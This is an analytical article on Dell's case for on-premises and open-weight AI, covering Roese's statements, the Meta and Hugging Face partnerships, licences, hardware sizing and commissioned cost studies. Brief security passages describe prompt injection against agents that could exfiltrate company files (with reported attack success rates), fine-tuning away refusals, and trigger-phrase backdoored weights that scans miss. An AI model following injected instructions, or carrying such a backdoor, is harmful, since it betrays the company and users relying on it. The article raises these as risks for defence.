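# John Roese's case for open AI models and Dell's partnerships with Meta and Hugging Face

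## John Roese and his argument for running AI in-house

John Roese is the global chief technology officer and chief AI officer of Dell Technologies, a Texas company that sells servers, storage systems and PCs. He argues that businesses should run AI close to their own data, on machines they control. Dell also promotes AI models that anyone can download. It began in 2023 with an agreement to support Meta's Llama 2, and in May 2024 it opened a portal for such models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. These are separate positions, though Dell's marketing often treats them as one. Roese has said far more about where a model should run than about who should be free to download it.

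Roese worked in network equipment at Cabletron, Enterasys, Broadcom and Nortel, and then in Huawei's North American research operation. ITPro's *Who is John Roese?* recounts that he joined the storage company EMC in 2012 and became Dell's technology chief after Dell bought EMC for $67 billion. Dell created the post of chief AI officer in September 2023 for Jeff Boudreau, who still held it in May 2024, according to ITPro's *Dell Technologies doesn't know where AI is headed* (2024). Roese held the post by the end of that year, so any statement by "Dell's chief AI officer" about the first Hugging Face deal came from Boudreau.

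According to his official Dell biography, *John Roese*, he is responsible for speeding up AI adoption both inside Dell and among its customers, and for making Dell the "undisputed thought leader" in enterprise AI. He is therefore both a large buyer of AI and a spokesman for a company that sells the hardware. He takes the same message to governments. Axios (2025) reported that his pitch to federal agencies in Washington in March 2025 was "I can show you with confidence this is actually achievable."

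### The basic terms

A language model is, for practical purposes, a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. Anyone who has the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model to get answers, which is called inference. The maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, under a licence the maker chooses. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and customers usually send their text to servers owned by the developer or a cloud company. They pay by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word.

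Open-source AI is a stricter label. It also requires freedom of use and enough information about code and training data for someone else to rebuild the system. Companies rarely keep the two labels apart. Dell introduced OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as "open-weight" and, a sentence later, as "fully open". Lewis, in *Accelerating AI Innovation*, puts the same models under "open-source", along with Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 3. (Arthur Lewis is president of Dell's infrastructure business, and much of what Dell has published in favour of open models carries his name.)

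On-premises means on computers that the organization owns or controls. A company that wants a general model to be useful on private data has two common options there. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the company's data and changes its weights, so it requires access to the weights or a developer willing to do the work as a service. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, works with any model and does not change the weights. Software searches the company's documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question.

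### Three markets

Roese thinks most companies have been watching the wrong part of the AI industry. In The Stack's *Dell's Chief AI Officer on "creating gods" and building an enterprise stack*, an interview from late 2024, he divided AI into three markets. The first is large-scale training, which he called "creating gods", where companies such as OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI compete to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. He said "probably 100 plus" customers were doing this on a very large scale, and that Dell was already earning several billion dollars a quarter from it. The second is what he calls classical AI, which puts intelligence into physical infrastructure. For example, a computer vision system interprets a scene and a generative model then summarizes the result. The third is enterprise AI, which he defined, in terms he called "quite boring, but accurate",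 as using existing tools to improve the processes that matter most to a business.

Executives who see xAI install a cluster of 100,000 machines may conclude that their companies could never do that. Roese said they are right, "because that's not even the market you're participating in." Their companies need a handful of working applications. Dell had found that four capabilities met most needs: a coding assistant, a content engine, a retrieval-based chatbot, and a framework for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Companies can buy some of these off the shelf.

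This seems right, and it has held up, but it shows only that an enterprise should get its model from somebody else, not whether it should rent a closed model over the internet, license one to run in its own building, or download one for free. A company that doesn't build a frontier model can still use one. The division also suits Dell, which sells to all three markets and had an interest in persuading hesitant corporate buyers that AI was within reach. Roese told The Stack that the enterprise market had been through a "slow gestation".

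### Why run it locally

Roese stated his position most clearly in *From Big Bang to Light Speed*, a blog post Dell published on 10 December 2025. The trade site TahawulTech carried the text under the title *In 2026, we'll see AI reengineer the entire fabric of enterprise*. Roese predicted that running models locally, "on premises or in controlled AI factories", would "become the norm" and "insulate organizations from external disruptions." An AI factory is Dell's name for a package of servers, storage, networking and software that a customer uses to run AI.

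He did not list the disruptions. The sentence comes in a passage on governance, where he complains that the industry rushed chatbots and agents into use without enough oversight. A local copy of a model would protect a company from a provider's outage, a sudden price rise, or the withdrawal of a model version it depended on. It would help less with regulation, the governance problem he describes at greatest length. In the Super Data Science podcast episode *Beyond "Agent Washing"* (30 December 2025), he said that he had "over a thousand jurisdictions around the world telling me what to do". The remedies he gave there, working with governments to harmonize the rules and avoiding heavily regulated uses at first, depend little on where the servers are.

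Roese gives a better-developed reason, based on data, later in the same podcast and in a video of his own that TechRepublic hosts. A language model by itself has no information about a particular business, so the business converts its records into forms that an AI system can use: databases searchable by meaning, and knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked items. Roese calls all of this the knowledge layer. The original records feed it only occasionally, but the AI system reads from it constantly, and agents write back what they have learned about how to do a job. He argues that it therefore belongs near the computers that run the AI rather than beside the old databases. Because it comes to hold some of a company's most valuable information, he also recommends putting it "in your factories, in areas that you can control".

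Most of that reasoning concerns distance, and would hold just as well if the AI and the knowledge layer were both in a public cloud. Roese himself says a company can do its computing on a device, at the edge of a network, in a cloud or in a data center. The case for using a company's own premises rests on the value of the knowledge layer and the risk that someone could steal it or the company could lose access to it. That worry is reasonable, but it is a judgement about security, and a company that trusts its cloud provider could decide differently. In the podcast, Roese also suggested that companies might use cloud providers' chips as a backup for their AI factories, to avoid buying expensive processors that would sit idle.

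By May 2026 he was putting more emphasis on cost and on using a mix of set-ups. In SiliconANGLE's *Stop bolting AI onto brownfield and start treating legacy as a feeder* (2026), he said that companies putting agents into production had found the costs of different set-ups "incredibly variable". He said they needed a way to "put the right workload in the right place to use the right model". This is a weaker claim than the prediction that running AI locally will be the norm, and he has offered little evidence by which to judge that prediction. He told the podcast that about 3,000 customers were building AI factories with Dell, which shows real demand but not what share of companies' AI runs locally.

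He also cites Dell's results from its last fiscal year before the podcast, when he said revenue grew by $10 billion and costs fell by 4%, a first in the company's 41 years. He credited a combination of people, process and technology, with probably fewer than 30 AI projects in use across the company. If he is right about the cause, the results are good evidence for choosing a few projects carefully. They don't show whether the models behind those projects ran in Dell's data centers or had public weights.

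### What he says about open models

Roese has made only a few brief statements about open models specifically. At Dell's annual conference in May 2024, he used Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model, to explain how companies avoid false answers. Nobody just takes Llama 3 and uses it, he said in ITPro's *The big obstacle isn't anything technical*; "you either fine-tune it or you connect it to your data" through retrieval, and then put safeguards around it. In the same interview, he said he would probably not use ChatGPT for "really proprietary confidential and mission-critical things", because it was a public service and more likely to make things up. These remarks suggest that he prefers a model that a company can adapt and surround with its own controls, but he did not argue in them that the model's weights should be public. At the same conference, he said in SiliconANGLE's *Quantum and intelligent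 agents* (2024) that companies now had "different model choices", but he did not rank them.

In the autumn of 2026, Roese spoke at a Dell event in New York about the written know-how that Dell gives its agents. *AI operational readiness* (Gayton, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It doesn't mean you can't use frontier models and open models." Dell's experts record how the company writes code, prices a deal or serves a customer, and the agent consults the resulting plain text file as it works. *AI operating model* (Faye, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said the file's value is that "it's a piece of text that other people don't know about". In this account, the competitive advantage lies in the company's knowledge, and the model is a part that a company could swap for another. His technical description of agents supports the same view. "The knowledge graph is truth. The LLM is opinion," he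 told the podcast. He counts both among an agent's four components, along with the connections to tools and data and the means for agents to communicate with each other.

That view suits open models, since a company that treats the model as a replaceable part can use a free one, but it suits closed models equally well.

The explicit case for openness comes mostly from Roese's colleagues. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, said in May 2024 that most enterprises would not train their own models and "will use open source models like Llama 3, Mistral, and others". Boudreau praised "the freedom of open-source GenAI models" when Dell (2023) announced its partnership with Hugging Face. Brad Maltz, also of Dell, said in November 2026 that token bills and concern over data sovereignty were pushing companies toward open-weight models (Knight, 2026, *GPUs alone won't carry enterprise AI pilots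 into production*). Roese recorded a video with Jeff Boudier, who runs product and growth at Hugging Face. Lewis's article on open access advertises the video but does not quote it, and the article's claim that open access is "the engine of technological progress" is Lewis's own.

Colleagues sometimes take Roese's words slightly further than he did. In Dell's *The Power of Small*, the engineer Daniel Cummins quotes his prediction about running AI locally to support the case for small, distributed data centers, and adds that this approach reduces dependence on outside cloud services. That is a fair reading of Roese, but the article's larger argument for small, specialized models is Cummins's.

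Much of this record comes from friendly settings. Several of the interviews appeared on theCUBE, the video studio of the technology site SiliconANGLE. Dell sponsored the 2024 segment, and theCUBE was a paid media partner for Dell's conferences in 2025 and 2026. SiliconANGLE says that sponsors have no editorial control. The podcast's host, Jon Krohn, mentioned on air that he and Roese had recorded a television advertisement for Dell's AI factory. The interviews are good evidence of what Roese thinks but much weaker evidence that he is right, because hardly anyone in them challenges him.

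### Local control and public weights

Dell's work with Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, shows why the two positions need separating. In May 2025, the companies announced that they would offer Cohere's software on Dell's AI factories. Roese promoted the deal that week in SiliconANGLE's *From avatars to AI factories* (2025), calling Cohere "a great example" of what a customer could run on such a system and consume "kind of as an appliance". He later made a video with Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang about the collaboration. In Dell's *AI with Your Data, Your Way*, Lewis promised that Cohere's agent platform, North, would run inside customers' infrastructure and keep sensitive data under their control.

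The privacy in that promise comes from the location of the computer, not from public weights. A bank that licenses North and installs it in its own data center keeps its data there whether or not Cohere lets anyone else download the model. Lewis makes nearly the same promise about the open models on the Hugging Face portal, saying that a customer's prompts and outputs stay in its own infrastructure.

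Roese told Fast Forward's *Dell's CTO and chief AI officer has one foot in the present* that Dell had also persuaded Glean, a start-up that sells AI search, to change its cloud product so that large companies could run it on their own premises. The line-up that Dell (2026) presented at its conference that year included Google's closed Gemini model through Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's software in a customer's own data center. Conversely, a company can use an open-weight model on a cloud provider's servers, and its data then leaves its premises just as it would with a closed model.

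If a model's weights are public, a company can keep a copy without negotiating with the developer, move it to another vendor's hardware, and modify it within the terms of the licence. A company that runs a licensed closed model locally can do these things only if its contract allows them. So when someone at Dell says "control", it helps to ask whether they mean control over the data or the model.

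Dell makes four arguments for open models, and the cases that follow test each one. Roese most often argues for control, by which he nearly always means control over location and data. He raised customization in his remark about Llama 3, but his later interest in knowledge graphs and text files weakens it as an argument for open weights, because those methods adapt a system without changing the model. In 2024, ITPro reported an estimate by Dell's Matt Baker that more than 80% of the applications Dell saw in private environments already used retrieval.

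Dell claimed that running Llama 2 on a customer's own premises would offer "better value over time with predictable costs". Roese is more careful, saying that costs vary a great deal and that companies should choose the model and where to run it to suit the job. Any saving also has to cover the cost of the hardware, which Dell sells. The fourth argument is for openness itself, on the grounds that public weights speed up progress and widen choice for everyone. Lewis makes that argument at length, but Roese has barely mentioned it.

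## Dell and Meta: from Llama 2 to Muse Glimmer

On 31 October 2023, Dell (2023) announced that it was working with Meta to help customers run Llama 2 on their own premises. Meta had released the model that July in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and businesses could already download it for free. Dell offered a "validated design", a set of servers and software that its engineers had tested together, with guides to installing and configuring them. It also added Llama 2 to its tools for working out how large a system a customer needs, and sold professional services to companies that wanted help.

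Roese does not appear in the announcement. Jeff Boudreau, then Dell's chief AI officer, said in it that the company was "making open-source GenAI more accessible to all customers". In a Dell blog post published alongside it, Shivani Agarwal of the AI marketing team wrote that the commercial goal was to be "the preferred on-premises infrastructure provider for customers deploying Llama 2". Because the weights were public, any other server maker could test Llama 2 on its own machines and compete for the same customers.

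### Running Llama 2 in-house

A model needs at least as much memory as its number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion model needs about 140 GB. Agarwal recommended the PowerEdge XE9680, a Dell server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 GB of memory, for a total of 640 GB. The model is too big for one chip but fits on two. A company could use the remaining 500 GB to run more copies or serve more people at once, since every open conversation also takes up memory. The 7-billion and 13-billion models need only 14 GB and 26 GB, so either fits on a single chip.

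Dell compared the sizes by asking each model for the capital of Texas. The 7-billion-parameter model answered Austin, then added that the question made no sense because Texas "does not have a capital city". The 13-billion model answered correctly but padded its answer with friendly remarks about Austin's history and culture. The 70-billion model, running on the XE9680, answered in one short sentence, which Agarwal described as "a concise and precise answer".

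The test shows that a small model can contradict itself on an easy fact, but not how often. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model may answer differently on a second try, and Dell printed only one answer from each. The server didn't affect the quality of the answers, because the same weights give essentially the same results on any machine that can run them. A careful buyer might have decided from this comparison that the 13-billion-parameter model was good enough, at less than a fifth of the memory, but a few hundred questions from the buyer's own business would have been a much better guide.

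### Customizing it

Agarwal wrote that uses such as chatbots and code development "require enterprises to train models on their own proprietary data". Dell tried three ways of doing this on all three sizes of Llama 2. Supervised fine-tuning, the most direct, gives the model example questions with the desired answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more likely. Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model. A common set-up needs 16 bytes per weight to hold the weight, the latest correction to it and a running record of earlier corrections. The 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need 1,120 GB, nearly twice what the XE9680 has.

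LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that memory use. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes these and trains two thin matrices to go with each one. The largest Llama 2 model contains matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, or 67,108,864 numbers each. At rank 16, a setting that the user chooses, LoRA trains one matrix of 8,192 by 16 and another of 16 by 8,192. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Multiplying the two produces a full-sized grid of corrections, which the software adds to the frozen original. The company still needs 140 GB for the frozen model, but it needs the 16 bytes per weight only for the thin matrices. It can also keep a single copy of Llama 2 and a separate small set of corrections for each department.

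LoRA's drawback is that two thin matrices can't express every possible change to a large one, so it tends to suit a house style, a document format or a narrow task better than a large body of new facts. P-tuning, the third method, leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short run of numbers that the software puts in front of every prompt.

More recent figures show a similar gap in hardware requirements. For Muse Glimmer, a newer Meta model with 30 billion weights, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a practical minimum of one 80 GB H100 for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA and eight for retraining every weight.

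Dell was right that a company with a model's weights can customize the model on hardware it could plausibly buy. But "require" was too strong, because by Baker's estimate the following May, most of the private applications Dell saw used retrieval, though some of those companies may have fine-tuned as well. Agarwal's post shows that the methods ran on Dell's servers, but it has no figures on how much the customized models improved, so it doesn't show that the methods were worth the effort. A customer that pays a closed model's developer to fine-tune it has to send its training data outside the company and doesn't keep the resulting weights.

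### How much control a local copy gives

A company that runs Llama 2 in-house keeps its prompts and documents on its own machines. Meta now also sells Muse Spark 1.2 as a service. According to Vercel, which resells access to AI models, the service's "Contributor" tier costs substantially less than the standard one, and in exchange Meta trains its models on what customers send and receive.

The company can also go on running the exact version it tested, and Meta can't switch that copy off from a distance.

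Agarwal went further, writing that companies running models on-premises can "guarantee uninterrupted functionality" and ensure that they comply with regulations. But a company's own servers also break down, and its staff then have to fix them. Running a model on-premises doesn't ensure compliance by itself either, because a law against biased hiring, for example, applies wherever the model runs.

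The company also has to do work that a provider would otherwise do, such as installing newer versions and watching for employees misusing the model. Anyone with access to the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and LoRA reduces the computing power this takes.

Security is probably the hardest part, because newer models take actions as well as answer questions. Ihab Tarazi, technology chief of Dell's infrastructure business, writes in an article on running Muse Glimmer on Dell workstations that "data never leaves your machine". That is true of the model's own calculations, but Meta designed Glimmer for agents, which read web pages, open files and operate other programs. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that follows them might send the company's files to an outsider.

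In a test reported in Hugging Face's article, such attacks succeeded against Glimmer 28.4% of the time. Google's Gemma 4, a model of similar size, did slightly better at 25.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 did worse at 40.3%. These rates are for deliberate attacks, not everyday use. Hosted models can also be vulnerable, but their providers can add filters and look for attacks across all their customers. A company that runs its own model has to build or buy those defences.

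### From the Llama licence to Apache 2.0

The Llama 2 licence allowed free commercial use, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask Meta for permission. Licensees could not use the model's output to improve other large language models, and they had to follow a policy that banned certain uses. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected within days. Meta's licence discriminated against particular users and fields of use, which the definition forbids.

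The objection to Boudreau calling Llama 2 "open-source" was correct. The distinction made little practical difference to most of Dell's customers, since hardly any company has 700 million users and few wanted to train a rival model. Dell's *Build the Future of AI with Meta Llama 3* later used the phrase "commercially permissive license", which was a fair description for those buyers.

Later versions of the licence loosened one restriction and added another. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta let users train other models on the output if they put "Llama" in the new model's name. That permitted distillation, which Dell's *Introducing Llama 3.1* recommended as a way to get a smaller model that runs on cheaper machines. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not allow companies based in the European Union to use the models. Dell's article promoting Llama 4 for on-premises use did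 not mention this restriction, although a German manufacturer worried about data sovereignty would have been an obvious customer.

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It lets anyone use, change and resell the model for any purpose, with no limit on the number of users, provided they keep the legal notices. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the licence "clean" and "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

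Even so, Glimmer is an open-weight model, not open-source AI in the strict sense. Greyling points out in *Meta Muse Glimmer* that Meta has not published the training data, so nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. Tarazi writes that open source lets developers "audit and validate what they are deploying". They can test how Glimmer behaves, but they can't check what it learned from.

Glimmer also needs much less hardware than Dell recommended in 2023. At two bytes per weight it takes about 60 GB, and one of the desktop machines Tarazi suggests has 128 GB. Willison ran an 18 GB version, compressed to roughly five bits per weight, on his own computer.

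Tarazi says Glimmer is competitive with similar-sized models on two tests, one of working in a command-line terminal and one of operating a desktop computer. That description is reasonable. In Hugging Face's table, Glimmer scores 51.7 on the terminal test and 65.9 on the desktop test, ahead of Gemma 4 (43.4 and 58.5) but well behind the Chinese model Qwen3.6 (60.7 and 75.6).

### Meta's changes of course

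In July 2024, Meta published the weights of its largest and best model, the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, so Dell customers could own a copy. Dell said it rivalled the best closed models. At two bytes per weight, the model needs 810 GB, and one XE9680 server has 640 GB. Dell's engineers therefore ran it on two servers, or on one after halving the storage to one byte per weight.

That stopped being true after Llama 4. In about August 2025, Meta began what its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. Raschka noted in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that the new Muse Spark was closed and available to developers only through Meta's own service. Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Spark, was the company's first open-weight language model in about sixteen months.

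On the day Glimmer came out, Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Three days before that release, Meta had launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, without releasing the weights of either. It had also already moved on to Muse Spark 1.3.

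*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, told Fried "we're still committed to open source", but that Meta would not say whether it would ever open the Wonder models. Later that month, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported Wang's explanation that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasted Meta's approach with a recent remark by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret.

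The licence also became stricter again. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) puts the 816-billion-weight model under Meta's own licence, "with limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free. Only the much smaller Glimmer has the Apache licence. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) found that several developers mix permissive and restrictive licences within one model family, so companies have to check the terms of the exact model they download. Meta's announcement also featured Muse Spark Open running on two Apple desktop computers. Supporting open weights gives Dell no special claim on a model, because every other hardware maker can run it too.

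Outside observers have offered different reasons for Meta's return to publishing open-weight models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributes it to the rising cost of inference and companies' wish to control their models. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* assumes that Meta's AI strategy was failing and the company needed a new one. Both explanations are guesses, but both give business reasons, which could change again.

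A company that has downloaded Glimmer can keep using it whatever Meta does next, because the Apache licence is permanent. But the company can't count on a successor. A business that built on Llama 4 in the spring of 2025 went more than a year without a newer open model from Meta, although it could have switched to one of the other developers' models, which improved during that time.

The difficulty of switching models depends on how the company adapted the old one. LoRA's corrections work only with the model they were made for, so the company would have to repeat the training, though it could reuse its examples. A document search system or a file of written instructions carries over with much less work, which supports Roese's later view of the model as a replaceable part. But the customization Dell advertised in 2023 ties a company more closely to one model, and so to a supplier that may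 stop publishing new ones.

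## The Dell Enterprise Hub on Hugging Face

If a company's supplier stops publishing models, the company has to find another model and get it running on its own servers. The usual place to look is Hugging Face, which hosts models, datasets and supporting software. Running a model well is harder than downloading it, because the program that runs it, the chip drivers and many settings have to be compatible.

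On 14 November 2023, Dell (2023) announced that it would build a portal with Hugging Face to do this work for its customers. SiliconANGLE's *Dell partners with Hugging Face to help enterprises deploy generative AI on-premises* (2023) reported the news the same day. Dell (2024) presented the finished portal, the Dell Enterprise Hub, on 20 May 2024, and it opened the next day. Roese appears in neither announcement, though he recorded the video with Hugging Face's Jeff Boudier. Dell also sells a consulting service that helps Hub customers choose a model and a use for it.

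### From the catalogue to a running model

Dell Enterprise Hub's *Quickstart* explains how a company can run Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, on a PowerEdge XE9680 server. An engineer opens the model's page in the catalogue, picks the server from a list of Dell machines and chooses how many of its chips to use. The page produces a command with suitable settings. The engineer runs the command on the server, which downloads a container with the program that runs the model. That program fetches the weights from Hugging Face, loads them into the chips' memory and accepts requests over the company's network. The page also provides sample code for testing the model.

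Dell Enterprise Hub's *dell-ai quickstart* describes a command-line tool that does the same job and lists the Dell machines that can run a given model. Either way, the company needs a Hugging Face account, and some developers make users accept their conditions before downloading their models.

The launch note from Dell Enterprise Hub (2024) promised to reduce "weeks of engineering work into minutes". That is believable for installation, but connecting the model to the company's documents, checking its answers and deciding what it may do usually take much longer, and the Hub helps less with those. In May 2025, Dell's *Simplifying AI Deployment* introduced some help with these tasks, a set of ready-made chat and document-search programs that customers can install the same way.

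Fine-tuning works similarly. In Dell's implementation guide, the engineer copies a different command, which fetches a training container and points it at the company's own dataset. AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool inside the container, then runs the training. If the resulting model is a compatible type, the company can load it into one of the Hub's standard containers.

### Choosing the settings

The best settings depend on how people use the model. A server that can answer many short questions a second will answer far fewer if each comes with a long contract. Dell Enterprise Hub's *Goodput Scenarios* therefore measures "goodput", the number of requests per second that a system can serve while meeting set targets. Engineers test each model with various settings, and the Hub recommends those with the highest goodput.

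For servers with Nvidia's H200 chips, the "balanced" target is 512 simultaneous users with prompts of up to 16,384 tokens. A second target is 2,048 users with prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and a third is 128 users with prompts of up to 32,000. The target for Dell's small GB10 desktop is four users.

None of these targets limits how long a user waits for an answer, a common complaint. The targets are also identical for the H200 and the newer, larger B300. They are a sensible starting point for a company that already has a server, but little help in choosing which one to buy.

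### Separate versions for software and weights

When the Hub opened, each container included the model's weights. According to Dell Enterprise Hub's *FAQ*, the Hub has offered only containers without weights since 1 February 2026, partly to make the containers smaller and partly to let customers update the software and the model separately.

If someone finds a security flaw in the software, the company can now replace the container without downloading hundreds of gigabytes of weights again. Because it knows the model hasn't changed, it doesn't have to evaluate a new one, but it should still repeat some of its tests, since a new version of the software can alter answers slightly.

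The drawback is that a company with only the container has no model. If the container has to fetch the weights from Hugging Face at startup, an outage there could stop it from starting. Dell says customers can store the weights in advance, even on machines with no internet connection, and any company that chose open weights for control should do so.

### The security checks

The Dell Enterprise Hub publishes its security procedures. Amazon Inspector, a commercial scanning tool, checks the containers every day for newly published flaws. The Hub also publishes a checksum for each container, a number computed from the container's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Customers can recompute the checksum after downloading and compare it with the published one.

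The containers also carry a digital signature, which shows that they came from Hugging Face's own build system on GitHub. The signature is a stronger check than the checksums because Hugging Face hosts both the containers and the checksum list, so an intruder with enough access could replace both. To forge the signature, the intruder would also have to get into the build system. Customers have to run both checks themselves, and they have good reason to do so after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

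Hugging Face scans the weights for malware and unsafe "pickle" files. Pickle is a way of saving data in Python, and opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it. The scans would not catch a model trained to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, because its file contains only ordinary-looking numbers. A customer would have to look for that by testing the model. Dell's *Scaling AI Securely* therefore overstates what the scans do when it suggests that they also protect against "manipulated or compromised model weights", though it warns that the scans may miss risks and that customers remain responsible for their own security.

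### From Llama to trillion-weight models

The early catalogue included Meta's Llama 3 and models from the French company Mistral. By May 2025, the hub offered Llama 4, Gemma 3 and China's DeepSeek R1 (Dell Enterprise Hub, 2025). That August, Dell added gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The two models have about 120 billion and 20 billion weights and use the Apache 2.0 licence. Dell customers could now run a model from OpenAI, the best-known closed developer, without sending OpenAI any data.

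In 2026, Dell added five Chinese models at once. The memory figures below assume half a byte per weight.

| Model | Developer | Total weights | Weights active per token | Memory for weights | Licence, according to Dell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | MIT |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | MIT |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | MIT |
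| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB | MIT |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 230 billion | 10 billion | 115 GB | Non-commercial |

Two techniques make models this large practical. Storing each weight in four bits, or half a byte, takes a quarter of the memory that two bytes would. DeepSeek V4 Flash therefore needs about as much memory as the largest Llama 2 did in 2023, though it has four times as many weights. The models also have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small share of the weights to produce each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because any of the weights might be needed for the next token.

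Dell recommends the PowerEdge XE9780 for these models. It has eight chips with 288 GB of memory each, or 2,304 GB in all, so even DeepSeek V4 Pro leaves plenty of room for users' conversations. But a company has to buy a large server even if only one employee will use Kimi K2.6.

The MIT licence, like Apache 2.0, allows commercial use. Dell lists MiniMax M2.7's licence as non-commercial but recommends the model for "professional office automation" and "enterprise productivity workflows". Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* also names it first among the models the Hub offers enterprises. A business would need to get MiniMax's permission or choose another model.

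Customers also have reason to be careful with the catalogue's performance claims. Dell says that DeepSeek V4 Pro leads open-weight models on a test of office work with a score of 1554, but also that MiniMax M2.7 has the highest score among open-source models on the same test, with 1495. These claims contradict each other, and Dell may have copied each one from the model's developer.

The catalogue changes quickly. Dell Enterprise Hub's *Updates* (2026) shows that Muse Spark Open arrived on the day Meta released it, followed the next day by Beam 1.0 from the American start-up Reflection. By late November, the Hub had also added Mistral Large 4. A customer can replace one model with another by running a different command, which reduces the risk of depending on any single developer. This is the best argument for the Hub, at least for companies that haven't fine-tuned their model.

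### The 62% and 87% claims

In its gpt-oss article, Dell estimated that running a model on its equipment costs up to 62% less than using a public cloud. The estimate comes from a study that Dell commissioned from the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group. In *Optimizing AI TCO*, Kaufmann (2025) modelled four years of running a 70-billion-parameter model for between 5,000 and 50,000 users. Owning the equipment cost 52% to 62% less than renting cloud servers, which Dell's *Achieve Greater ROI with AI in Your Datacenter* identifies as Amazon's, and up to 75% less than paying OpenAI for GPT-4o.

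The 62% comes from comparing owning a server with renting one. The same kind of open model runs on both, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of open weights over closed ones. Dell's article then invites readers to add the savings from avoiding API fees, the charges for using a developer's model over the internet. But a company that runs an open model on a rented server doesn't pay those fees either.

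The estimated savings had also shrunk. A year earlier, Kaufmann (2024), in *Understanding the Total Cost of Inferencing Large Language Models*, estimated savings of 69% to 75% over rented servers for a model of the same size. That study covered three years and the later one four, and the extra year should have increased the savings because the owner has already paid for the machine. Falling cloud prices are a likely explanation for the drop.

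In May 2026, Dell claimed that deskside workstations could save customers up to 87% over two years compared with cloud APIs, and break even in as little as three months. These claims did not cover the Hub. The analysis behind them is *The Economics of Agentic AI* (Lewis and Shrout, 2026), from the research firm Signal65. (This is Mitch Lewis, not Dell's Arthur Lewis.) Dell and Nvidia supplied the performance data and hardware prices, and a footnote in Dell's *AI on Your Terms* confirms that Dell commissioned the work.

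The 87% saving is for a workstation that costs about $135,000 and runs about 60 coding agents. With electricity, the workstation costs $138,000 over two years, compared with $1.06 million for the cloud. Savings for other machines and tasks ranged from 28% to 98%. Lewis and Shrout assumed that the agents could work 24 hours a day, 260 days a year, and keep the machine 80% busy, which comes to roughly 28 billion tokens a month. For desktop machines, they included the cost of electricity but not of staff to maintain them.

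The choice of models matters even more. The workstation runs Nemotron 3 Super, a free Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. For the cloud, Lewis and Shrout used average prices of $5.54 per million tokens read and $28.97 per million written, before discounts. For simple office work, they used cheaper models at $0.37 and $1.78. If a model at those lower prices could do the coding, the two-year cloud bill would be about $70,000, half the cost of the workstation. The cheaper model might not be good enough, but the study also doesn't test whether Nemotron is as good as the expensive models.

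A newer study, Signal65's *The Economics of Agentic AI* (2026), which Dell and Nvidia also paid for, makes a fairer comparison. Data center systems cost up to 68% less than open-weight models on Amazon's cloud, and up to 94% less than the leading closed models. Dell's equipment was cheaper in every case Signal65 modelled, but in one case by only 8%.

### When a server pays for itself

A company can check such claims against its own bills:

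months to break even = purchase price / (monthly bill avoided − monthly running cost)

An illustrative server costs $400,000 to buy and $10,000 a month to run. If it replaces 20 billion tokens a month at $2 per million, the company avoids a $40,000 monthly bill and saves $30,000 a month after running costs. The savings cover the purchase price in about 13 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

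| Assumption | Monthly bill avoided | Monthly running cost | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $40,000 | $10,000 | 13 |
| 10 billion tokens a month | $20,000 | $10,000 | 40 |
| 5 billion tokens a month | $10,000 | $10,000 | Never |
| $8,000 a month more for staff | $40,000 | $18,000 | 18 |
| Price of $1 per million tokens | $20,000 | $10,000 | 40 |

Many companies would fall in the lower-volume rows. Signal65's *Governing AI Economics* (2026) reports that 30% of survey respondents used more than 10 billion tokens a month in 2025, a share projected to rise to 61% by 2028.

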